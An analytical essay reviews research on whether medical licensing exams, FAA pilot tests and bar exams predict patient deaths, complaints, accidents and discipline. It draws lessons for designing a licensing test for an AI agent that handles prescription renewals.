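In Ontario, the regulator picks some doctors at random and sends other doctors to review their practices. These reviews are probably the best outcome measure in the Canadian research, because the reviewers can recognize poor care when the patient does not. *Doctor scores on national qualifying examinations predict quality of care* (Wenghofer, Klass and colleagues, 2009) found that doctors with poor scores had more than three times the risk of an unacceptable review. *The Quebec-Ontario Follow-up Study* (Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz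 and colleagues), a broader report on the same doctors, gives a relative risk of 6.66 for a written score two standard deviations lower. The Medical Council of Canada, which ran both exams at the time, paid for the broader report. But only 15 of the 208 doctors reviewed were judged unsatisfactory, so two or three different verdicts could have changed either figure a great deal.

The follow-up report also contains the evidence closest to the renewal agent's work. Doctors in the Quebec group started 5,259 patients on drugs for high blood pressure, and 29 percent of them had stopped taking all such drugs within two months. The risk of stopping was 26 percent lower for patients whose doctor had a written score two standard deviations higher, partly because high scorers more often changed the dose or the drug in the first month. A patient who feels light-headed on lisinopril may need such a change.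 Among patients still on treatment after two months, the doctor's communication score predicted who would stay on it. But no score predicted whether the doctor had chosen the cost-effective drug that Canadian guidelines recommended.

Other results were just as uneven:

- Patients with uncontrolled asthma made 36 percent fewer visits to the emergency room if their doctor scored two standard deviations higher on the key feature problems. No other score made a difference.
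- Antibiotics do nothing for viral infections, yet 24 percent of patients with one received them. Women with higher overall scores prescribed them less often, but men with higher overall scores prescribed them *more* often.
- Higher scores on the key feature problems went with fewer of these useless prescriptions for both sexes.

The report covers 14 outcomes and seven exam scores, which allows 98 comparisons. At the usual significance threshold, about five would appear significant by chance alone, so the individual figures call for some caution. The evidence is stronger for the key feature problems than for the other scores, because they predicted complaints, asthma emergencies and antibiotics, but not the peer reviews.

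Good care may also depend as much on the office as on the doctor. *Association Between Maintenance of Certification Examination Scores and Quality of Care*, from the National Board of Physicians and Surgeons (NBPAS), makes this point about a study of American doctors who had taken an exam to renew their specialist certificates. NBPAS offers a rival certificate, so it has its own reasons to doubt the exam. Doctors who scored in the lowest quarter had a mammography rate only 6.2 percent below that of doctors in the top quarter. People who prepare well for exams may also run well-organized practices, where a nurse reminds patients that they are due for a test.

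### Discipline by American boards

Researchers have compared scores on the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) with disciplinary action by state medical boards. Cuddy, Young and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Relationships Between USMLE Performance and Disciplinary Action in Practice*, found that a score one standard deviation higher on the Step 2 test of clinical knowledge was associated with about 25 percent lower odds of discipline. *An Examination of the Associations Among USMLE Step 3 Scores*, which covers 275,392 doctors who passed Step 3 between 2000 and 2017, found that a Step 3 score one standard deviation higher was associated with 23 percent lower odds. Step 1, which tests basic science, no longer predicted discipline once the researchers accounted for the later steps.

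Step 3 includes computer-simulated cases in which the candidate manages a patient through a series of decisions. These cases resemble an AI agent's work more than any other part of the USMLE does, but they predicted discipline less well than the multiple-choice questions. Each standard deviation increase in score was associated with 11 percent lower odds of discipline for the cases and 17 percent lower odds for the multiple-choice questions. A few long cases usually give less consistent scores than hundreds of short questions, which may fully explain the difference. The result still tempers the Canadian finding, because questions about critical decisions may predict better than questions about facts only if the exam has enough of them.

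Medical boards often discipline doctors for dishonesty, drug use or sexual misconduct, so it is not obvious why medical knowledge should predict discipline. Ignorance may lead to some of the cases, but it seems at least as likely that diligent people both study harder and behave better. If so, exam scores partly measure diligence. They would still help predict how a doctor will behave, but they would be a poor reason to think that teaching a careless doctor more pharmacology would make him less likely to be disciplined.

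### Deaths in hospital

In 2014, John Norcini and colleagues reported on 60,958 hospitalizations of patients whose doctors had graduated from medical schools abroad. Each additional standard deviation in a doctor's Step 2 score was associated with about a 4 percent lower risk of death for the patient.

Their second study, published online in 2023 and in print in 2024, also included American graduates. It used 196,881 hospitalizations in Pennsylvania from 2017 to 2019 for heart attack, heart failure, stroke, pneumonia or chronic lung disease. More than 1,750 family doctors and general internists treated the patients. Each one-standard-deviation increase in a doctor's average USMLE score was associated with 5.5 percent lower odds of a patient dying in hospital. Because deaths were rare, the difference in risk was nearly the same. The USMLE programme presented the results in *New Study* (2023)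 as further support for its role in licensing doctors.

The Sheriff of Sodium, a blog on medical training, makes the most detailed criticism in its *Journal Club*. Several of its objections concern who was left out of the data. Norcini and colleagues excluded every doctor who identified as a hospitalist, meaning one who specializes in treating hospital patients. They also excluded patients who moved between hospitals, and small hospitals tend to transfer the patients most likely to die. The blog also objects that attributing each death to one doctor ignores the emergency physicians, consultants, radiologists and night staff who treated the same patient. *Decoupling the United States Medical Licensing Examinations (USMLEs) From the Medical Curriculum* also calls attributing each death to one doctor an oversimplification.

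The last objection is weaker than it seems, because if hospital records credit patients to the wrong doctor more or less at random, the error should hide a real relationship, not create a false one. A more serious problem is that residency programmes use USMLE scores to choose their trainees, so high scorers get better training and, later, jobs in better hospitals. Their patients might do better even if the knowledge the exam tests made no difference. The blog suggests that medical school prestige, or even grades in organic chemistry, might predict deaths just as well.

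Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025), in *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, reanalyzed the same Pennsylvania data with a model that separates differences between doctors from differences between hospitals. They kept 150,907 patients, treated by 1,744 doctors in 170 hospitals. About 12 percent of the variation in the likelihood of death was between hospitals and only 5 percent was between doctors. Each standard deviation increase in a doctor's score was still associated with 6 percent lower odds of death, with a plausible range from 1 to 11 percent. Since 2.7 percent of the patients died, that is roughly one fewer death for every 640 patients per standard deviation.

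This is a check on the method rather than separate evidence, because the patients are the same. After adjustment for exam scores, patients of foreign-trained doctors had 17 percent lower odds of dying than patients of American graduates. That is nearly three times the difference associated with one standard deviation in USMLE score. Either where a doctor trained matters more than her score, or the model omits something important about the patients and hospitals. Such an omission could also distort the estimate for scores.

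### Exam scores against supervisors' ratings

A larger study answers some of these objections. *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2024) covered 455,120 hospitalizations of patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers older Americans. The doctors were 6,898 newly trained hospitalists, the group missing from the Pennsylvania study. The study compared doctors within the same hospital, so the results cannot be due to high scorers joining better hospitals, though they could still be due to better residency training.

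The exam was the American Board of Internal Medicine's certification exam, which doctors take after residency to qualify as specialists, rather than the USMLE. Patients of doctors who scored in the top quarter were 8.0 percent less likely to die within seven days than patients of doctors who scored in the bottom quarter. Overall, 3.5 percent of patients died within seven days, so the difference was about 0.28 percentage points, or one death in 350 admissions, with a margin of error from one in 220 to one in 920. At 30 days the relative difference had shrunk to 3.5 percent, but 8.8 percent of patients had died by then, so the absolute difference was about the same. This suggests that the higher-scoring doctors did more than delay some deaths by a week or two.

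The doctors in the study had an average of 66 of these admissions each, too few for a hospital to detect a difference of one death in 350 from one doctor's record. A difference that small would also hardly matter to a patient choosing between two doctors. But if one AI agent handled 350,000 equally serious cases, the same difference would mean 1,000 deaths.

High scorers also asked for help slightly more often. Their patients saw specialists 2.4 percent more, about one extra consultation for every 40 admissions. The Quebec family doctors with high scores also referred more patients. Neither study shows whether the extra consultations were appropriate, but the results hint that the exams partly measure whether a doctor knows when to hand over a case.

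Gray and colleagues then compared the exam with the judgment of people who had watched the doctors work. American residency programmes rate every trainee against "milestones" in areas such as medical knowledge, patient care, communication and professionalism. Neither the overall rating at the end of residency nor the knowledge rating predicted any of the outcomes. Patients of highly rated doctors were an estimated 2.7 percent more likely to die within a week, with an uncertainty range from 5.2 percent less likely to 10.6 percent more likely. The study may therefore have missed a small link between high ratings and lower mortality, but the ratings did not predict outcomes better than the exam did.

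Supervisors' ratings look more useful when the outcome is how patients felt about the doctor. *Trainee Physician Milestone Ratings and Patient Complaints in Early Posttraining Practice* (Han, Hamstra and colleagues, 2023) compared patient complaints about 9,340 doctors in their first year of practice with the doctors' earlier ratings for professionalism and communication. A scoring system that gives more weight to serious complaints put 4.7 percent of the lowest-rated doctors in its high-risk group, against 2.9 percent of those who had just met the target for graduation and 1.6 percent of those rated above it. After adjustment for specialty, practice setting and other factors, doctors below the target had about 20 percent higher odds of being in a worse complaint category. However, only 34 of the 316 doctors in the high-risk group had been among the lowest-rated.

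*Trainee-Physician Milestones Ratings and Patient Experience Surveys in Early Unsupervised Practice* (Chen, Mylod and colleagues, 2025) found something similar in 87,885 survey responses about 1,349 new primary care doctors. Doctors with higher communication ratings received the best possible overall score from 83.2 percent of patients, compared with 79.7 percent for doctors with lower ratings. Chen and colleagues describe the evidence on clinical results as less clear. They cite work by Kendrick and colleagues in which new general surgeons' combined ratings did not predict complications or deaths within 30 days of an operation.

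The Canadian exams also predicted complaints, so the pattern is not simply that exams predict deaths and supervisors predict complaints. No one has compared exam scores and supervisor ratings as predictors of complaints in the same group of American doctors. Still, a supervisor who works beside a trainee for years can easily tell whether he is rude or unreliable. It is much harder for her to notice that his patients die slightly more often, and she may hesitate to give a low rating to someone she likes. The hospital results therefore matter to anyone who expects supervised deployment to reveal what an exam misses, because watching an agent at work may be a poor way to detect rare errors unless someone also tracks what happens to the patients.

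### Who did the research

Nearly all the people who produced this evidence had some stake in it. The main ties are as follows.

| Study | What the researchers compared | Result | Ties to the exam or rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamblyn and colleagues, 2007 | Communication scores two standard deviations apart | 38 percent more upheld complaints for the lower score | The exam body helped fund the study, and three of the 14 authors worked there |
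| Cuddy and colleagues, 2017 | Step 2 scores one standard deviation apart | About 25 percent lower odds of discipline for the higher score | Most authors worked for the two organizations that own the USMLE |
| Norcini and colleagues, 2024, and Abulela and colleagues, 2025 | USMLE averages one standard deviation apart | About 6 percent lower odds of death in hospital for the higher score | The National Board of Medical Examiners, co-owner of the USMLE, carried out both; candidates' fees paid for the first |
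| Gray and colleagues, 2024 | Top and bottom quarters on the certification exam | 8 percent fewer deaths within seven days for the top quarter | Four of the six authors worked for the board that sets the exam |
| Han and colleagues, 2023 | Professionalism and communication ratings below and at the graduation target | About 20 percent higher odds of a worse complaint category below the target | Some authors worked for the body that runs the ratings, others for the centre that built the complaint score |

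The other owner of the USMLE is the Federation of State Medical Boards, which issued this December's recommendations on autonomous AI.

A financial interest does not make a result wrong. Exam bodies hold the scores, so they inevitably do much of the research, and they have published results unfavorable to their exams, such as the finding on antibiotic prescribing by high-scoring men. The risk comes from the many small choices in an analysis. The Sheriff of Sodium describes an experiment in which 29 research teams used the same data to estimate whether soccer referees gave more red cards to darker-skinned players. Their answers ranged from 11 percent lower odds to nearly three times the odds. Such choices could easily create or erase an effect of 6 percent, and outsiders cannot test the USMLE figures because they do not have every doctor's scores. The Canadian results and the hospitalist study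 involve different exams and patients, which is the best reason to believe that the general pattern is real.

### Does requiring the exam make patients safer?

Even if doctors with higher scores do give better care, it does not follow that a country protects its patients by making doctors pass an exam. Archer and colleagues looked for evidence of that benefit in a 2016 review for Britain's medical regulator, which was planning its own national exam, and found none. Studies showed that better doctors do better on the exams, but no one had compared patients' outcomes before and after a country introduced one, or brought in an exam in stages with a control group.

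Both things could be true at once for several reasons. Nearly everyone who takes the USMLE eventually passes, so it keeps few people out, and medical schools and residency programmes might have stopped some of them anyway. An exam can also deter competent doctors from abroad, and a town with no doctor is not obviously safer than one whose doctor scored below average.

Requiring an exam might also help patients in ways that a correlation between scores and outcomes wouldn't show. When the USMLE added a clinical skills test, more than a third of the medical educators who answered a survey said their schools had changed what they taught. If an exam makes every candidate study harder, the patients of high and low scorers both benefit, so comparing the two groups would miss the improvement.

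Swanson and Roberts, whom Archer and colleagues quote, find the link between exam scores and better care "compelling" and think it helps justify wider use of national exams. The link is a fair argument for testing doctors in some form, but it does not show what a compulsory national exam adds to the tests that medical schools already give. Archer and colleagues also worry that the reassurance offered by a national exam could draw attention away from other kinds of regulation.

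Canada has twice licensed doctors who had not passed its clinical skills exam, creating something close to an experiment. When it introduced the exam in the 1990s, provinces licensed 52 doctors in the Ontario and Quebec study who never passed it. At the average rate, those doctors would have had about ten upheld complaints over the whole period, too few for a useful comparison. Canada stopped offering the exam in 2021, and doctors who never had to take it are now entering practice. Researchers could compare their complaints and peer reviews with those of the doctors just before them, although the pandemic disrupted the training of both groups.

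A board that licensed AI agents could design a cleaner test from the start. It could randomly choose which clinics require the exam and which rely on supervised work alone, then count the prescriptions in each group that a doctor would have stopped.

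## Do pilot tests predict accidents?

Aviation offers a clearer outcome measure than medicine. Many things besides the doctor can cause a patient's death, and usually nobody investigates the death. After a plane crash, government investigators reconstruct what the pilot did and can look up the pilot's record of official tests. But crashes are rare, which keeps the studies small.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses American pilots. According to AviationPros' *Additional FAA efforts could help identify and mitigate safety risks*, candidates typically complete a training course and must pass two tests. One is a written test of knowledge, and the other is a practical test in which an examiner questions the candidate and then watches them fly. With further training and tests, pilots can add an instrument rating, which allows them to fly through cloud using instruments alone. Once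 licensed, private pilots need only a review with an instructor every two years. Airline pilots keep taking proficiency checks, mostly in simulators, for as long as they fly.

### Pilots who crashed and pilots nearby

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes but does not license pilots. Its 2005 study, *Risk Factors Associated with Weather-Related General Aviation Accidents*, connects pilots' test records with their accidents in private and business flying, not airlines. Investigators compared 72 accidents that happened in cloud or poor visibility between August 2003 and April 2004 with 135 other flights. Each comparison flight was within 30 miles and 30 minutes of an accident, in similar weather, under the same flight rules and with the same number and type of engines. Investigators found these flights using flight-tracking software and calls to nearby airports,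 and every pilot they contacted agreed to take part.

The NTSB borrowed this case-control design from public health, where researchers use it to study rare diseases. Starting with the crashes is faster than following a large group of pilots for years until enough of them crash. The matched flights show what is normal among pilots who flew in the same weather and landed safely.

The NTSB used FAA test records to calculate each pilot's pass rate across the private, commercial and instrument tests, and called anything under 70 percent low. A pilot who had passed three tests and failed two would have a rate of 60 percent. Spence (2005), in *Expect to keep a closer eye on the weather*, reported that about 14 percent of the accident pilots had a low pass rate on written tests, against 6 percent of the others. On practical tests, the figures were 28 and 16 percent.

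The NTSB then put nine factors into one regression, which estimates how each relates to accidents while holding the other eight constant. Each factor's p-value is the probability of seeing a relationship at least that strong by chance if the factor were actually unrelated to accidents. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| Factor | p-value |
|---|---|
| Instrument rating | 0.002 |
| Age at first certificate | 0.004 |
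| Previous accident or incident | 0.029 |
| Planned length of flight | 0.049 |
| Purpose of flight | 0.152 |
| Pass rate on practical tests | 0.173 |
| Ownership of the aircraft | 0.279 |
| Highest certificate held | 0.533 |
| Total flight hours | 0.788 |

The pass rate on practical tests misses the threshold, and the written pass rate is not in the model. With only 72 accidents and nine factors, the study could easily have missed a real effect of moderate size, so these results don't show that the tests are useless. The strongest factor in the table, whether a pilot has an instrument rating, is also partly a test result, because pilots have to pass more tests to get the rating. Pilots without it were about five times as likely to have an accident. But the rating also takes extra training, and people who fly for a living usually have it, so the data don't show how much of the difference comes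 from the tests. The NTSB explains the effect of age similarly, saying that people who learn to fly by 25 are more likely to want a career in aviation, which brings more training and closer oversight.

The simpler comparison is not strong evidence for the tests either. The difference on written tests is based on about ten accident pilots and eight others, and more than 70 percent of the accident pilots had good records on practical tests. Every licensed pilot eventually passed, so the study compares only people who passed easily with people who passed after failing.

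The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2005) to the FAA concluded that failures on both kinds of test are associated with a higher risk of a weather accident, and that its findings apply to private pilots generally. Even if they do, a poor test record would be a weak reason to ground anyone. About one active pilot in 330 had an accident each year, and weather played a part in about 6 percent of accidents in 2004. That is about one weather accident a year for every 5,500 pilots. If the 16 percent of pilots with low practical pass rates have 28 percent of those accidents, their annual risk is still only about one in 3,100.

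The NTSB asked the FAA to find and help pilots whose overall history suggests a risk, but did not propose grounding them. That history would include earlier accidents and incidents. Pilots who had one, even one unrelated to weather, had about three times the odds of a weather accident. The margin of error is wide, from almost no increase to nearly ninefold.

### Missing every weather question

The NTSB also found a flaw in the written test. The private pilot version has 60 questions, on average 12 of them on weather. A candidate who got all 12 wrong could still score 80 percent, and the pass mark is 70. Yet weather-related accidents caused one in four deaths in private and business flying in 2004.

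Adding all the answers into one total, which testing specialists call compensatory scoring, would also let the renewal agent score 90 percent while getting every handover wrong. The NTSB recommended a minimum number of correct weather answers, but the FAA still had no such minimum in 2018, according to researchers quoted in the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association article *Weather a shaky subject for pilots in survey*. The pilots and students those researchers surveyed averaged 58 percent on a separate set of weather questions.

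Kane's warning that short sections can fail good candidates applies here. If the FAA applied its 70 percent pass mark to weather alone, candidates would need nine correct answers out of 12, and one who knows 80 percent of the material would fail about one time in five by chance. If the minimum were six, the same candidate would fail about four times in 1,000, and someone who missed every question would still fail. A low minimum on each critical topic therefore removes most of the danger of compensatory scoring without rejecting many good candidates.

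A candidate who fails one area of the practical test fails the whole test. Just over three-quarters of private pilot applicants passed with the FAA's designated examiners between 2007 and 2012, according to Flight Training (2013). A retake may cover only the area the candidate failed. The magazine describes a candidate who had trouble with system malfunctions, took two hours of instruction, and passed a week later in 30 minutes. Candidates can therefore qualify without doing everything well on the same day.

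### Who gives the test

Designated examiners are private individuals whom the FAA authorizes to give practical tests, and they depend on applicants for business. Examiners with a reputation for toughness soon lose that business, according to Flying's *The Front Lines*. The article describes an examiner who lost their credentials after someone they had passed had an accident in a small Cessna. The oral exam had lasted about 20 minutes and the flight about 25, but the examiner had ticked off every item in the test standards. The examiner had also flown a six-hour trip that day.

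If lenient examiners often let unsafe pilots through, later accident rates should differ by type of examiner. Knecht and Smith (2013), in *Effects of Training School Type and Examiner Type on General Aviation Flight*, looked for this difference in FAA data by comparing 1,868 pilots who had serious or fatal accidents between 2003 and 2007 with 63,951 who did not. Pilots tested by a designated examiner had accidents about as often as those tested by their own school. Accident rates were also similar for pilots from schools with an FAA-approved programme and pilots who had learned from independent instructors.

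Pilots tested by the FAA's own inspectors seemed to have fewer accidents than those tested by designated examiners, but the result rests on 22 accident pilots, and Knecht and Smith call it unreliable. The advantage also appears only after the statistical model adjusts for flying hours and other factors. In the raw counts, about 3.1 percent of the inspectors' candidates were in the accident group, compared with 2.9 percent of the examiners'. Knecht and Smith also had to drop about three-quarters of the accident pilots, mostly because they could not find out who had trained and tested them.

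The study did not use test scores. Its results could mean that all examiners apply roughly the same standard, or that the standard has little effect on accidents. The story of the hurried examiner is probably more useful to an AI licensing board, because developers who could choose and pay their examiners would have the same influence over them.

### Failing, retraining and passing

A pilot's certificate is the same however many attempts it took, and in 2005 pilots could fail the written and practical tests any number of times. The NTSB objected to unlimited failures after an Air Sunshine accident in July 2003, because the pilot had failed nine practical tests over 15 years. It asked the FAA to study whether pilots got adequate retraining after a failure, and to limit the number of failures if necessary.

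The NTSB's *Loss of Control on Approach* (2010) describes a similar record behind a much deadlier accident. On 12 February 2009, Colgan Air Flight 3407 was approaching Buffalo, New York, when its stall warning went off and the crew failed to recover. The crash killed all 49 people on board and one person on the ground. The captain had failed four FAA flight tests, in 1991, 2002, 2004 and 2007, and passed each of them between three days and six weeks later. When he applied to Colgan in 2005, he disclosed only the first failure. In 2006 he failed one of the airline's recurrent checks, partly on "general judgment", then retrained and qualified again. The FAA's *Colgan Findings* (2022) state that nobody had properly identified or dealt with his continuing weakness in basic aircraft control. The airline's electronic training records were not detailed enough for a proper analysis.

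A cargo flight ten years later raised the same problem. The NTSB's *Rapid Descent and Crash into Water* (2020) concerns Atlas Air Flight 3591, a Boeing 767 that was descending toward Houston on 23 February 2019. The first officer's wrist or watch probably touched a switch that makes the plane accelerate and climb. The acceleration probably gave him the false sensation that the nose was pitching up. He pushed the nose down and wrongly called out that the plane was stalling. The plane crashed 32 seconds after the switch moved, killing all three people aboard.

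The NTSB ruled out the pilots' certificates and qualifications as factors in the Atlas crash, but it found that the first officer had "fundamental weaknesses in his flying aptitude and stress response" and had reacted impulsively to surprises during training at several employers. AIN's *NTSB Cites Pilot Actions in Atlas Crash* (2020) reports that he had failed flight checks and needed extra training to pass the oral exam for the 767. He had hidden part of this history from Atlas. The airline also overlooked his failed attempt to become a captain at his previous employer, and the law required it to check only the past five years, as an NTSB presentation (2020) noted.

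In both cases, the certificates showed only that the pilot had eventually passed, while the full record showed a pattern of failures. That is a good reason to keep the full record. But accident reports make such patterns look more predictive than they are, because investigators study the records of pilots who crash and rarely study equally poor records of pilots who don't. In the 2005 study, about one in six of the pilots who landed safely had a low pass rate on practical tests.

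After the Atlas crash, the NTSB wanted a national database that would include training a pilot had started but not finished. Records would be searchable by certificate number so that applicants could not leave out an employer. An AI licensing board could ask a developer for the agent's passing score and every failed attempt, including those by earlier versions.

### Testing decisions in the air

Practical tests cover decision-making. By 2005, candidates for any certificate had to show that they could recognize dangerous weather, obtain forecasts and make the related decisions. In 2016, the FAA began replacing its practical test standards with ones that add risk management to each task.

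Under the older standards, much of the test consisted of set manoeuvres. In *Examining the Content Validity of the FAA Private Pilot and Commercial Pilot*, Blickensderfer, Schumacher and Summers (2007) surveyed 139 flight instructors about them. The instructors rated each task from 1 to 5 for how often real flying requires it and for how important it is, and the researchers multiplied the two ratings. Normal takeoffs and landings scored almost 24 out of 25. Eights on pylons, in which the pilot flies a figure of eight around two points on the ground, scored lowest, at 3.9. Some instructors said this manoeuvre often took the most training time.

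The survey makes a fair case against eights on pylons, but its scale undervalues emergencies. Because the scale counts frequency as well as importance, an emergency approach and landing scored only 9.1, lower than flying a rectangular course over the ground. Examiners who used such a scale to design a test for renewal agents would fill it with routine refills and leave out most of the messages that need a doctor. Blickensderfer and colleagues also point out that their survey covers only the content of the test. Finding out whether test results predict performance would take research on actual flights.

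Decisions staged for an exam also differ from those on a real trip. A candidate expects the examiner to simulate an engine failure or describe worsening weather, and loses nothing by choosing to turn back. On a real trip, passengers may be waiting, and the cloud may close in so gradually that the pilot never reaches a clear point of decision. The NTSB makes a related criticism of simulator research, saying that it does not reproduce "the complex demands placed on pilots" in real flights.

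Airline checks can be predictable too. The Atlas captain's proficiency checks in May 2016, September 2016 and August 2017 each included one stall, always in a turn with the plane set up for takeoff. A pilot who expects a stall can practise the recovery, but on the day of the accident the first officer needed to recognize that the plane was not stalling.

Still, he had reacted badly to unexpected events in staged training scenarios more than once, and the people who decided whether to hire him saw too little of that evidence. His case suggests that a scenario can test judgment if it contains a real surprise and the examiner records how the candidate reacted, as well as whether they passed.

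Such records still depend on the examiner's opinion. The Colgan captain failed a check partly on general judgment, but two years later, in late 2008, the check pilot who trained him on a larger aircraft in the simulator described his decision-making as very good. He may have improved, or one of the two assessments may have been wrong. He passed a simulator check that November and a check on a normal flight in December, about ten weeks before the crash.

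Two accidents cannot show whether simulator checks predict how pilots fly on ordinary trips. To find out, researchers would have to compare check results with later performance for all the pilots at an airline, including those who never have an accident. In 2020, the NTSB recommended a similar effort, a confidential clearinghouse where airlines would pool anonymous data on how well different selection methods predict success in training and on the job. As proposed, the clearinghouse would cover pilot selection, so airlines would have to add the results of recurrent checks to learn whether those predict later performance.

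## Do bar exams predict lawyers' failings?

Law has no equivalent of a crash investigator. A client who gets bad advice may never find out, and if she does, she can seldom tell whether another lawyer would have done better. Bar examiners decline to predict how those who pass will perform, but other researchers have compared exam results with two outcomes: ratings by colleagues and judges, and discipline by the state. The main studies of these outcomes differ more in their conclusions than in their numbers. The ratings study concludes that the exam has little value, while the discipline study warns that lowering the pass mark would harm clients.

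### How colleagues rate new lawyers

Scott, Goggin and colleagues (2024), in *Putting the Bar to the Test*, contacted all 1,414 lawyers who had taken Nevada's bar exam between 2014 and February 2020 and joined the state bar. Of these, 524 (37 percent) took part in return for a $10 gift card and some credit toward their compulsory training. The researchers asked each participant to name two supervisors, two peers and a judge who knew their work.

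These people rated the lawyers on 26 scales of skills and traits, such as legal research, listening, practical judgment, honesty and coping with stress. Marjorie Shultz and Sheldon Zedeck, a law professor and a psychologist at Berkeley, had developed the scales for *Identification, Development, and Validation of Predictors for Successful Lawyering* (2008). Each scale runs from 1 to 5, with examples of how a lawyer at each level behaves, so that one person's 4 means roughly the same as another's. The lawyers also rated themselves on five of the scales.

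Scott and colleagues used each lawyer's first exam result, so the data include 84 people who failed at first and passed later. Including them reduces range restriction, which weakens a correlation when researchers can follow only people who passed. The data still exclude people who never passed.

The table shows how much higher the ratings were, as a percentage of five points, for lawyers who passed first time or who scored one standard deviation higher. An asterisk marks statistical significance. These figures adjust for age, gender, race and time since the exam. The last column is unadjusted and gives the largest share of the variation in any group's ratings that each exam result explained.

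| First-time result | Self | Peers | Supervisors | Judges | Variation explained, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 1 | 1 | 5* | 6 | 12 percent |
| Overall score | 1* | 0 | 2* | 4* | 12 percent |
| Multiple-choice questions | 2* | 0 | 2* | 3 | 10 percent |
| Essays | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3* | 2 percent |
| Ethics essay alone | 0 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 7 percent |
| Performance test | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 percent |

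Scott and colleagues consider these effects too small to matter in practice. They add that about half the lawyers who initially failed the bar exam later had ratings at or above average.

However, the percentages make the effects look smaller than they are. The lawyers gave themselves an average of 4.2 out of 5, and all three groups of outside raters gave higher ratings. Almost all the ratings fell between 3 and 5, so a difference of 0.2 points, which the table shows as 4 percent, is a noticeable part of the range. The last column is a better guide. The exam's best result there, 12 percent of the variation explained, is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.35, but peers' ratings barely rose with the score. Richard Trachok, a co-author who chaired Nevada's board of bar examiners, has described the relationship between multiple-choice scores and ratings in different terms. Nevada Lawyer's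 *Bar Exam News* (2023), which he co-wrote, calls it "negligible, although positive", while his *The Nevada Plan* (2024) calls the correlation "slight, yet measurable".

The ratings are also an imperfect measure. The lawyers chose who would rate them, and a rater who scored a lawyer highly on one skill tended to do so on all of them. Scott and colleagues take this as evidence that the scales measure a single quality, effectiveness, but raters who simply liked some lawyers more than others would produce the same pattern. Supervisors, peers and judges agreed only modestly about the same lawyer, so no exam could correlate strongly with all three groups' ratings.

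The performance test is the part of the exam most like a lawyer's work, because candidates carry out practical tasks instead of recalling rules. But it explained far less of the variation than the multiple-choice questions did. The reason may be its small number of tasks, as with the USMLE's simulated cases.

### A test of judgment for lawyers

Shultz and Zedeck had originally developed their scales to learn whether law schools could find better future lawyers by looking beyond college grades and the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), a test of reading and reasoning. They invited 15,750 students and graduates of two California law schools, Berkeley and Hastings, to take a set of new tests online, and 1,148 did, or about 7 percent. (The figure of over 3,000 graduates in their 2011 article, *Predicting Lawyer Effectiveness*, covers the whole project, which lasted several years.) Supervisors,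 peers and the participants themselves then supplied about 4,000 evaluations.

One of the new tests was a situational judgment test. A sample question concerns a volunteer on a political campaign who has missed meetings and left his work undone. The options include speaking to him, asking the campaign director to do so, and doing the work for him. Another test, the biographical inventory, covered past behavior, such as how often someone had attended workshops to become a better student.

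The presentation *Predicting Lawyer Effectiveness* gives the correlations with rated performance:

- The LSAT predicted eight of the 26 skills. Its highest correlation was 0.15, and two of the eight were negative.
- The situational judgment test had an overall correlation of 0.245.
- The biographical inventory had an overall correlation of 0.376.
- Two personality scales, for emotional adjustment and agreeableness, had correlations of 0.10 to 0.30 with 20 of the skills. A scale for being excitable had a correlation of −0.286.

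A correlation of 0.245 is useful but small. If scores and ratings follow a bell curve, a lawyer in the top half on the judgment test has about a 58 percent chance of being in the top half for effectiveness. The chance is about 62 percent for the biographical inventory.

The comparison with the LSAT also gives the new tests an advantage. Participants had taken the LSAT before law school, whereas most took the new tests when they were already working as lawyers. Both schools admit people largely on their LSAT scores, so participants' scores probably varied less than those of all applicants, which tends to weaken correlations. Shultz and Zedeck based the scoring of the judgment test and the biographical inventory on their own data, which can inflate correlations, so the results need to be confirmed in a separate group. Participants' careers also didn't depend on their answers, whereas law school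 applicants might exaggerate, for example, how many workshops they had attended. Shultz and Zedeck call the project exploratory and ask for a larger study.

They nevertheless describe their correlations as impressive, partly because the new tests predicted nearly all of the skills. Yet the bar exam's best result in Nevada, about 0.35 on the same scales, lies between the results for the judgment test and the biographical inventory. If the judgment test is promising, it is hard to call the bar exam useless, unless its average result is much worse than its best one.

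The most successful predictor in the Berkeley study was based on questions about what people had done rather than what they would do. This fits the Colgan and Atlas crashes, where the pilots' histories were more informative than their certificates.

### Exam scores and discipline

In *The High Cost of Lowering the Bar* (2019), Anderson and Muller collected the public records of 240,707 lawyers who joined the California bar between 1975 and 2016. Only 2.7 percent had a record of discipline or had resigned with charges pending. Almost no lawyers were disciplined in their first ten years of practice, but the proportion reached about 5 percent by 35 years.

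California does not publish individual exam scores, so Anderson and Muller estimated them:

1. They looked up each lawyer's law school and the typical LSAT scores of its students between 1996 and 2006.
2. They used national data on the link between LSAT and bar scores to estimate the school's average bar score.
3. They gave that average to every graduate of the school.
4. They then modelled how the chance of discipline varied with estimated score and years in practice, using 104,992 lawyers.

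The method estimated school averages well. For Stanford, it gave 1605 on California's 2,000-point scale, and the actual average in July 2016 was 1620.

California's pass mark was then 1440, and law school deans wanted to lower it, at one point to between 1330 and 1360. In Anderson and Muller's model, a lawyer who scores exactly 1440 has an 8.8 percent chance of being disciplined over a 35-year career. The chance rises to 16.8 percent at 1350 and 19 percent at 1330. A typical lawyer who passes on the first try has a 3.7 percent chance.

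These projections are weaker than they look. The model assigns every graduate of a school the same estimated score, so it shows only that graduates of less selective schools face more discipline. Those graduates may earn less, and may more often work alone and handle clients' money. Anderson and Muller accept that such differences could explain the result. The figures for 1330 and 1350 are also extrapolations, because every lawyer in the data had eventually met California's higher standard.

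Their second analysis is more convincing because it concerns the bar exam itself rather than the LSAT. Most lawyers who join the California bar in December have just passed the July exam on their first attempt. Those who join in June took the February exam, which has many more repeat candidates. After 35 years, 4.7 percent of the December group had faced discipline, compared with 9.1 percent of the June group. Allowing for the mix of first-time and repeat candidates in each group, Anderson and Muller estimate rates of about 3.8 percent for people who passed first time and over 12 percent for people who had failed before. Differences in money and type of practice could still account for some of this gap.

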